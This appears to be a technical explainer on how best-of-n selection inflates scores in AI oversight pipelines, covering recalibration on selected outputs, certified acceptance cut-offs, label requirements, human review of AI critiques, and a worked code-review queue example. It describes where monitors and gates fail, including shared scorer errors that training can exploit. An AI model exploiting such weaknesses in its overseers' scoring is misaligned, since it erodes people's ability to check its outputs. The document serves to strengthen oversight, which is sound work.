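The same overstatement appeared in GEPA, a published tool that evolves prompts and returns the one with the best validation score. With 16 validation questions and a budget of 1,000 scored answers, GEPA's validation scores implied a gain of 38.8 points on TREC when the real gain was 19.2, and a gain of 18.8 on Banking77 when the real gain was 1.2. With 256 questions, the implied and real gains differed by at most 3 points. But the larger set did not make the returned prompts better, partly because scoring each candidate on more questions left less of the budget for finding new ones.

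A developer who tries twenty scoring prompts on the same 50 labelled cases and keeps the best is running a loop of this kind. The winning prompt's accuracy on those 50 cases will be too high, even if every label is correct.

### What 64 new questions can measure

Hu and Tang compared several ways to report how much a loop had improved. One was to score only the starting and current instructions on questions that the loop never used for selection. The table covers 151 runs with 16 selection questions, in which the real gain averaged 6.2 points. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which counts large misses more heavily.

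| Estimate of the gain | Extra answers to score | Average error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop's own scores | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Loop's own scores, after shrinkage | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 new questions | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 new questions | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 new questions | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The 64 new questions required a tenth as much testing as the loop itself. They removed the average error and also the error that all the versions in a loop shared, which shrinkage had left in place. But a single estimate was still off by about 6 points, nearly as much as the average gain. A developer would need a few hundred questions to measure gains of a few points.

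Scores from new questions can be less accurate than scores from reused ones. In loops with 256 selection questions, the loop's own scores had a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 points for scores from 64 new questions. The loop's scores were slightly biased because they reused questions, but they were more accurate overall because they drew on four times as many.

These results also depended on answer keys. "Fresh" meant new labelled questions, so the researchers could mark each answer right or wrong, and fluent writing did not affect the marks. A reward model that scores its own rationale again provides none of that protection.

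### Calibrating on the rationales that win

With enough labelled cases, a developer can correct the reported probability directly. Instead of calibrating on single outputs, Zhuang and colleagues, who built the StartLux-Decision verifiers, calibrate on the outputs that selection returns. Adapted to rationales, their method has five steps:

1. Run the full procedure on labelled cases, with the same scorer and selection rule as in use, at several values of n.
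2. For each case, record the winning score, the mean of all the scores, n, and whether the winning verdict was right.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts whether the verdict is right.
4. Adjust the predictions with isotonic regression, which matches them to the observed shares of right verdicts without ever giving a higher prediction a lower final value.
5. Report the adjusted prediction in place of the winning score.

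The logistic regression has the form

log-odds that the verdict is right = b₀ + b₁ × winning score + b₂ × mean score + b₃ × n + b₄ × log n,

where the labelled cases determine the five coefficients.

The earlier example of easy and hard cases shows why n and the mean score are inputs. A "high" winner was right less often as n grew, and you could usually tell from the other scores whether the case was easy or hard. With both inputs, the system can report a lower probability for cases that look hard, and a human reviewer can spend time on those.

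Zhuang and colleagues tested this approach in 184 settings, with a calibration method suited to each. In some, the system chose the best of n responses. In others, it used confidence to decide when a model should reason further or pass a question to a larger model. Average confidence minus accuracy ranged from −11.7 to +20.5 percentage points after ordinary calibration, and from −2.7 to +2.1 after calibration on the returned outputs. For best-of-n selection alone, the second range was −1.2 to +0.3, including at values of n they had not used to fit the correction.

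These are average gaps, so errors in opposite directions could cancel within a setting. The correction also depends on the cases used to fit it. When the researchers applied corrections to other datasets, up to 6.1 points of overconfidence remained. A change of model, task or n may require new labelled cases.

Unlike shrinkage, calibration on labelled cases does not require separating noise from real differences between rationales, or error shared by all rationales from error specific to one. It estimates how often verdicts like this one are right, and every source of error affects that frequency. If the scorer overrates all rationales by 0.05, the labelled cases reveal it. They also reveal a tendency to overrate fluent arguments, provided that such arguments are as common and as often wrong in the labelled cases as in later use. The method does not change which rationale is chosen, and it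 gives a probability that the verdict is right without assessing the argument.

### Cut-offs for accepting a verdict

Many systems accept a verdict without human review if its score is above a cut-off. A developer can certify the cut-off by using labelled cases to show with high confidence that no more than, say, 5% of accepted verdicts are wrong. As with calibration, the guarantee applies only to outputs like those in the labelled set.

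At n = 16, Zhuang and colleagues certified cut-offs on single responses for a target error rate of 5%, then applied them to the highest-scored responses. The error rate exceeded the target in 44 of 67 pairings of a verifier with a response-generating model. No pairing exceeded the target when they certified the cut-offs on selected responses instead.

Stronger selection made the difference larger. With 256 responses to choose from, the single-response cut-offs allowed error rates of 12.9%, 11.6% and 7.8% for three sizes of verifier. Cut-offs certified on selected responses reduced the rates to between 3.3% and 3.7%.

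One group of verdicts can have a high error rate even when the overall rate is acceptable. Suppose 90% of the accepted verdicts are "no bug" and 2% of those are wrong, while 10% are "bug" and 30% of those are wrong. The overall error rate is 4.8%, which meets a 5% target, but 30% of the reported bugs do not exist. A developer who needs a guarantee for reported bugs has to certify that group separately, with enough labelled cases from it.

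### How many labelled cases a guarantee takes

Balaji calculated the smallest number of cases that can support such a guarantee. Suppose the true error rate among accepted verdicts is just above the target, α. The chance that m accepted cases contain no errors is then at most (1 − α)ᵐ. The developer needs m to be large enough to make this chance small, because otherwise an error-free result could easily be luck.

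Balaji allowed a 10% chance of certifying a bad cut-off and tested up to 20 possible cut-offs. Dividing the 10% equally gives each one an allowance of 0.005. An error-free run is therefore convincing only if

(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ 0.005, or m ≥ log(0.005) / log(1 − α).

For a 10% target, this gives 50.3, so the developer needs 51 error-free cases above the cut-off. The final column below applies the same formula to a single cut-off that the developer fixes in advance.

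| Target error rate | Error-free accepted cases, 20 cut-offs | Error-free accepted cases, one cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24 | 11 |
| 10% | 51 | 22 |
| 5% | 104 | 45 |
| 1% | 528 | 230 |

These are minimums. If 5% of the accepted cases are wrong, certifying a 10% target takes about 195 accepted cases. The labelled set must be larger still, because the cut-off rejects some of it. If the cut-off accepts a quarter of cases, getting 51 accepted cases takes at least 204 labelled ones.

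With too few cases, the procedure usually certifies nothing and accepts no verdicts. The guarantee still holds but can be worthless. A 10% failure rate covers every run a developer might make, including those that certify nothing. If only 5% of runs certify a cut-off, all of those cut-offs could miss the target without breaking the guarantee. In one of Balaji's simulations, the procedure certified a cut-off in 0.4% of runs, and 69% of those cut-offs missed the target. Most missed only slightly, with a median error rate 11% above the target (such as 11.1% instead of 10%).

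Testing many cut-offs is one reason so few solutions are accepted. Balaji's alternative fixes the list of cut-offs beforehand, starts with one strict enough to be promising but loose enough to accept enough cases, and moves to looser ones until one fails. Because it stops at the first failure, each test can use the full 10% allowance. Across 21 model-scorer pairs, with the target error rate set at three-quarters of the model's ordinary rate, this raised the average share of solutions accepted from 5% to 16%.

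Balaji used the original procedure to certify cut-offs on the highest-scored of 32 solutions, which makes the guarantee valid for selected outputs. Selection made certification harder in three of the four main combinations of model and scorer, where the system accepted 0.5% of solutions or fewer on average. In the fourth, selection raised the accepted share from 9% to 22%, because the scorer was good enough for selection alone to bring the error rate below the target.

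Much of this is due to the small calibration sets. One model had 74 problems, and its target required about 30 error-free solutions above the cut-off. The other had 122, and its target required about 50. More labels would help, but how much depends on how reliably the scorer ranks right solutions above wrong ones. Balaji simulated the improved procedure, without selection, for a model that is wrong 16% of the time and a target error rate of 12%. About 500 labelled problems were enough to accept half of all solutions when a right solution outscored a wrong one 76% of the time, but even 3,000 were too few when it did so only 66% of the time.

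A certified cut-off can also fail on new tasks. Balaji applied cut-offs from GSM8K to other benchmarks, mostly of common sense and logic. The error rate among accepted solutions exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 combinations where the models' ordinary error rate on the new task was above the target, and in none where it was below. Accepted solutions typically had an error rate 94% as high as that of all solutions to the new task, so the cut-off barely separated right solutions from wrong ones.

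## Which corrections should an oversight pipeline apply, and in what order?

An oversight pipeline is the chain of sampling, scoring, selection and human review that people use to check an AI system's outputs. A chosen rationale can serve as a reward in training, as a gate that accepts an output or sends it to a person, or as an argument for a human reviewer to read. An inflated score does different harm in each use, so each use needs a different correction.

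Berman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about A/B tests. They simulated two-version experiments with 20 to 100 participants and compared the published corrections on several targets. The table lists the methods they recommend for reducing bias. "Difference" is the gap between the versions, measured in standard deviations of individual outcomes.

| Difference | To estimate the winner's own value | To estimate the best version's value | To pick the best version |
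|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Any method |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | No correction |
| 0.8 | No correction | No correction | No correction |

Cross-fitting picks the winner with half the data, estimates its value with the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the results. The bootstrap resamples the data many times to estimate how far winners' estimated values tend to exceed their true values, then subtracts that amount from the winner's estimate.

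Removing bias usually makes an estimate more variable. A company that replaces its current version only when confident of an improvement may therefore reject a good change because the corrected estimate is too uncertain. Berman and colleagues also found no method that was best in every setting. Shrinkage, for example, requires an estimate of how much the true values vary, and that estimate is poor when there are few options.

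### A reward or a gate

If every reward were 0.15 too high, a training method that compares responses to the same request would be unaffected, because the same responses would still earn the higher rewards. The harm comes from overstating some responses' rewards more than others'.

Suppose a response's reward is the highest score among its rationales, and the rationales for two equally good responses score 0.70 on average. With the noise in the earlier example, a response with 16 rationales would earn about 0.90 and one with four would earn about 0.82. Giving both responses the same number of rationales does not fully solve the problem. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 for one response and 0.15 for the other, the highest of 16 averages 0.79 for the first and 0.97 for the second. Training would then favour responses whose rationales receive more variable scores.

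A developer can avoid both problems by sampling the same number of rationales for every response and using their average rating or the share of votes as the reward. Neither the average nor the share rises just because the scores are more spread out.

The remaining errors are those the rationales share, and training can exploit them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of four oversight games in which every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger. A reward model that passed a check before training may therefore not be reliable afterwards.

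A gate compares a probability with a cut-off, so the probability must be accurate. It should reflect how often the verdicts that pass the gate are right, which corresponds to the winner's own value in the table. Recalibrating on selected outputs addresses this rate directly.

### Choosing an argument for a person to read

Selection affects what a human reviewer reads, even if the reviewer never sees the score. OpenAI researchers studied selected critiques in two early projects, both with models far weaker than today's.

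Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to summarize texts, criticize summaries and judge whether a critique was valid. They scored a critique's helpfulness as

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)),

where "Yes" means that the critique is valid and helpful. They had the model write a critique even when an answer was perfect, so a separate score had to show whether there was anything to criticize. Large models improved their summaries more by sampling critiques and revising from a good one than by revising without a critique.

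People who saw model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. Most of the flaws they reported came straight from the model, and these were about as numerous as all the flaws that unassisted people found. The assisted group therefore added only about half as many flaws of its own as the unassisted group found, although some of the model's critiques must have covered flaws that people would have found anyway.

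McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, built CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code. It begins with four partial critiques, each of which must quote a passage of the code and comment on it. A reward model keeps the best two, CriticGPT writes four continuations of each, and the process repeats. After four rounds there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidates. The system keeps the one with the highest value of

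reward model's score + bonus × number of quoted passages.

The size of the per-point bonus controls the length of the chosen critique. Suppose a critique with two points scores 1.0 before the bonus and one with five points scores 0.7. The short critique wins 1.10 to 0.95 with a bonus of 0.05 per point, but the long one wins 1.45 to 1.30 if the bonus is 0.15.

Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this trade-off by changing the bonus, but they did not know which balance would be best for training. For a human reader, the best balance depends on how much time each mistake wastes. If a missed bug wastes ten hours and an invented one wastes half an hour, a comment is worth showing if it has more than about a 5% chance of being right. This assumes that the reader checks each comment properly and doesn't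 start ignoring them.

Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. Teams of a contractor and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, partly because the contractors often deleted its comments. They added their own comments less often than they deleted CriticGPT's.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study with 45 expert scientists, compared AI and human reviews of papers from Nature-family journals and found a similar trade-off in newer models. Points from the top-rated human reviewers were factually correct 92.3% of the time. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were 6 to 10 percentage points less accurate but raised more significant issues.

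### What the reviewer should see

How the system presents its work affects whether people catch its mistakes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways of displaying an AI fact-checker's work on examples where the AI had low confidence. Showing only the evidence it had found, with the search results, raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, about the same as the 61.5% they reached without help. Some of the other displays helped more when the AI was right but did more harm when it was wrong, so they produced no overall gain.

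*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested showing people the model's top two answers on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the 46 questions that the model had answered correctly. On the other 76, it rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The paper interprets the difference as overreliance, but accuracy did not fall on either set of questions.

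Relying on an AI can also be worthwhile overall. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked requests for court rulings against defendants who had not responded. They caught most of the AI's wrong recommendations but followed some, and they gained more from the right recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones.

Reviewers may also become less independent when they all read the same argument. In a very small test in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The 2026 paper suggests that the shared critique may have anchored the four readers' ratings. The AI rated its own critique 8 and found nothing wrong with it.

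Showing judges both sides of an argument may help. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they saw a debate. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so this rise is no evidence of a real effect. Weaker AI judges had mixed results, so a developer can't assume that a way of presenting arguments that helps people will also help a model in the same role.

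These experiments compared forms of assistance, so they do not measure the harm from showing someone the most convincing of sixteen arguments. They do support showing material that the reviewer can check. For the code review, the display should include:

- the number of rationales and the split of verdicts, 6 for "bug" and 10 for "no bug";
- the best rationale on each side;
- evidence for each claim, such as an input that crashes the function or the line with the length check;
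- a recalibrated probability, if the developer has one, instead of the winning score of 0.96.

The split matters because two opposing arguments shown side by side look equally well supported, even if fifteen rationales support one and only one supports the other. The larger group also has more chances to produce a high score. If the scores on both sides have the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.11, the best of ten will exceed the best of six by about 0.03 on average. The gap between 0.96 and 0.93 in the code review is the same size, so the reviewer should not treat a difference of that size as evidence.

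Reading two rationales takes longer than reading one. A developer with limited reviewing time could show the opposing rationale only when the verdicts disagree, since a unanimous case has none.

### The steps in order

The order matters because each step changes what the next one has to correct. A new selection rule changes which verdicts the system returns, and recalibration changes the numbers that a cut-off uses.

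| Step | Main cost | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record n and every verdict and score | Storage | Hidden disagreement and unnoticed changes in n |
| 2. Check on labelled cases that the scorer beats chance | Labels | A scorer that ranks rationales almost at random |
| 3. Compare choosing with voting | Little, with the same labels | A high score that overrules a correct majority |
| 4. Shrink or recalibrate | More labels, for recalibration | Overstated quality or confidence |
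| 5. Set cut-offs on selected outputs | More labels | Too many wrong verdicts passing the gate |
| 6. Audit a random sample | Reviewers' time every week | Mistakes that all the rationales share, and gradual changes |
| 7. Repeat when the model, n or the task changes | New labels | Corrections that no longer fit |

A pipeline needs all seven steps when it acts as a gate. It can skip the cut-offs when it produces a reward for training or an argument for a human reader. If the reader sees no number, the pipeline can also skip recalibration.

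Recording everything takes little storage, since sixteen rationales of a thousand words each take up about 100 kilobytes. The record should include any attempts the system discarded before retrying, because they count towards n.

Labels are the main expense. CriticGPT's contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to review one piece of code, so 300 labels at that pace would take 250 hours. McAleese and colleagues used bugs that contractors had inserted into working answers and documented, as well as natural errors. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder to find on average, but they were unlike a model's usual mistakes. The natural ones were easier to find because the set included only errors that a person had already caught. Using labels from only one of these sources could lead to misjudging the scorer.

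The comparison in step 3 should also cover several values of n, since accuracy may peak when n is small. For step 4, recalibration suits estimates of the probability that a verdict is right, while shrinkage suits estimates of an argument's quality.

The audit in step 6 has to include outputs that the gate accepted, because nobody else looks at them. The auditor should first judge the output without seeing any rationale, so that the system's argument can't influence this first judgement. But people working alone miss many bugs, and CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than contractors did. The auditor should therefore record the first judgement, read the best rationales on both sides, and then record a second.

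### A scorer that barely beats chance

Step 2 may show that selection has little to offer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models choose between proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers rated 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher rated, with strong confidence, at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

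The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher's choice 60% of the time. The others scored as low as 41%, and none was distinguishable from chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time.

The noise model used earlier shows what 60% would mean for selection. If true values and errors are normal, the better of two random options gets the higher score with probability

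1/2 + arcsin(h) / π,

where h is the square root of the reliability ratio. A probability of 60% gives an h² of about 0.10, so only a tenth of a winner's lead is real. If rationales differ in true quality by a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest-scored of sixteen would look 0.28 better than average and be 0.03 better.

This is only a rough translation. The TASTE pairs have unusually large differences in rated quality, which should make them easier to judge than random pairs. But some of the labels are probably wrong, which makes a good model look worse. The models also chose between proposals, not rationales, so the result doesn't show that they would judge arguments about code equally badly.

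Some of the errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Before giving up on a scorer that fails step 2, a developer can therefore try both orders and a different prompt, then test the new version on fresh labels.

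Readers of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that the comparison with people was unfair. The researchers could discuss their ratings and the models could not, and neither had much time or information. Baig and colleagues replied that the models could use extra reasoning instead. Fable 5 improved from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, but most other models did not benefit consistently from extra reasoning.

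The labels also needed checking. Before the discussions, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for strongly confident ratings made after discussion, and requiring a two-point gap raised it further. The ratings and discussions took researchers about 90 hours. If two experts agree no more often than chance, a developer cannot use their labels to tell whether a scorer works, so the developer should have some cases labelled twice before testing the scorer.

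If the scorer still fails, the developer should replace the scores with a vote. The reviewer can see a random rationale from each side. A person should decide the important cases.

### One review queue

In an invented example, a company's programmers submit 2,000 code changes a week. A reward model writes sixteen rationales for each change, and a separately trained scorer rates them. The company wants to skip human review for some of the changes that receive a "no bug" verdict, and it wants at most 5% of the changes that skip review to contain a bug.

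The team has 900 labelled changes, which resemble those in the queue and took about 750 hours to label. It divides them at random into three sets of 300, one each for choosing a rule, fitting a correction and testing the cut-off.

To check the scorer, the team uses the 120 changes in the first set for which the rationales reach different verdicts. For each change, they draw one rationale with the right verdict and one with the wrong verdict. The right one has the higher score in 77 cases, or 64%. Random scoring would nearly always give a figure between 41% and 59%, so the scorer has some ability to rank rationales.

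To choose a rule, the team tries three on the same 300 changes. All three give the same verdict on each of the 180 unanimous changes, and 171 of those verdicts are right.

| Rule | Right on 120 disputed changes | Right on all 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 84 | 85.0% |
| Top-score selection | 86 | 85.7% |
| Keep the top eight, then vote | 94 | 88.3% |

Selecting the top-scored rationale corrects 15 of the majority's mistakes but introduces 13 new ones. Filtering before the vote corrects 14 and introduces 4. The team adopts the filtered vote and shows reviewers the highest-scored rationale on each side.

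**Recalibrating.** In the second set, the top rationale for the winning verdict scores 0.93 on average, but only 87% of the verdicts are right. The team fits a correction using the top rationale's score, the average of all sixteen scores and the margin of the filtered vote. For a change like the one with the pagination loop, where "bug" won by five votes to three, the correction lowers the reported probability from 0.96 to 0.66.

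Before looking at the third set, the team sets a cut-off for "no bug" verdicts, accepting those with a recalibrated probability of at least 0.95. In that set, 180 changes meet the cut-off, and four of them contain bugs. If the true bug rate among accepted changes were 5%, a sample of 180 would contain four or fewer buggy changes about 5% of the time. This is below the 10% chance of wrongly approving a cut-off that the team had allowed, so the cut-off passes. The same cut-off on the original scores would have accepted 220 changes, 18 of them (8%) with bugs.

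The gate now accepts about 1,200 changes a week and sends 800 to reviewers. At 50 minutes per review, this saves 1,000 hours a week. But if 2.2% of accepted changes contain bugs, as in the third set, about 27 buggy changes get through every week. The company cannot determine from the certificate whether that is acceptable.

**Auditing.** Each week, the team reviews 60 randomly chosen changes that the gate accepted, which takes at least 50 hours. It investigates if four or more contain bugs. If 2% of all accepted changes contain bugs, this would happen by chance in about 3% of weeks. If the rate rose to 10%, the team would investigate in about 86% of weeks. A single week's audit would often miss a smaller rise, so the team also adds up the results over several weeks.

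**Repeating.** Two months later, the company replaces the reward model with a newer one that finds more bugs. The old correction no longer applies, because the new model's scores may be higher or its rationales more alike. The team sends every change to reviewers until it has tested the new model. It can reuse the old labelled changes for testing if they still resemble the queue and neither the model nor the scorer saw the labels in training. It also needs some new changes for the final test, because it has already seen how the old cut-off performed on the third set.

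### With only 50 labelled cases

Suppose a smaller team has the same queue but only 50 labelled changes, and the rationales disagree on 20 of them. About 96% of the time, a scorer that ranks rationales at random would put the right one first in 6 to 14 of those 20. The team could recognize a very good scorer, but one that is right 64% of the time would usually look no better than chance.

The 50 changes cannot support a gate with a 5% target either. If 25 of them pass a cut-off chosen in advance and none of those contains a bug, the team can be 90% confident only that the error rate is below about 9%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5%, at least 45 of the 50 would have to pass, with no bugs among them.

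The team should therefore use a simple majority vote and approve no change based on a score. Reviewers should still check every change and spend the most time on those with split verdicts. They should see the vote count and one randomly chosen rationale from each side, but no probability. Shrinkage needs no labels, but it would miss errors that the scorer makes repeatedly.

The 50 labels can still reveal a serious failure. If the majority is right on only 30 of them, the reward model is probably not accurate enough to guide the reviewers at all. Meanwhile, the team can label 60 randomly chosen changes a week, including unanimous ones. After 15 weeks it will have 900 new labels, enough to start again at step 2.
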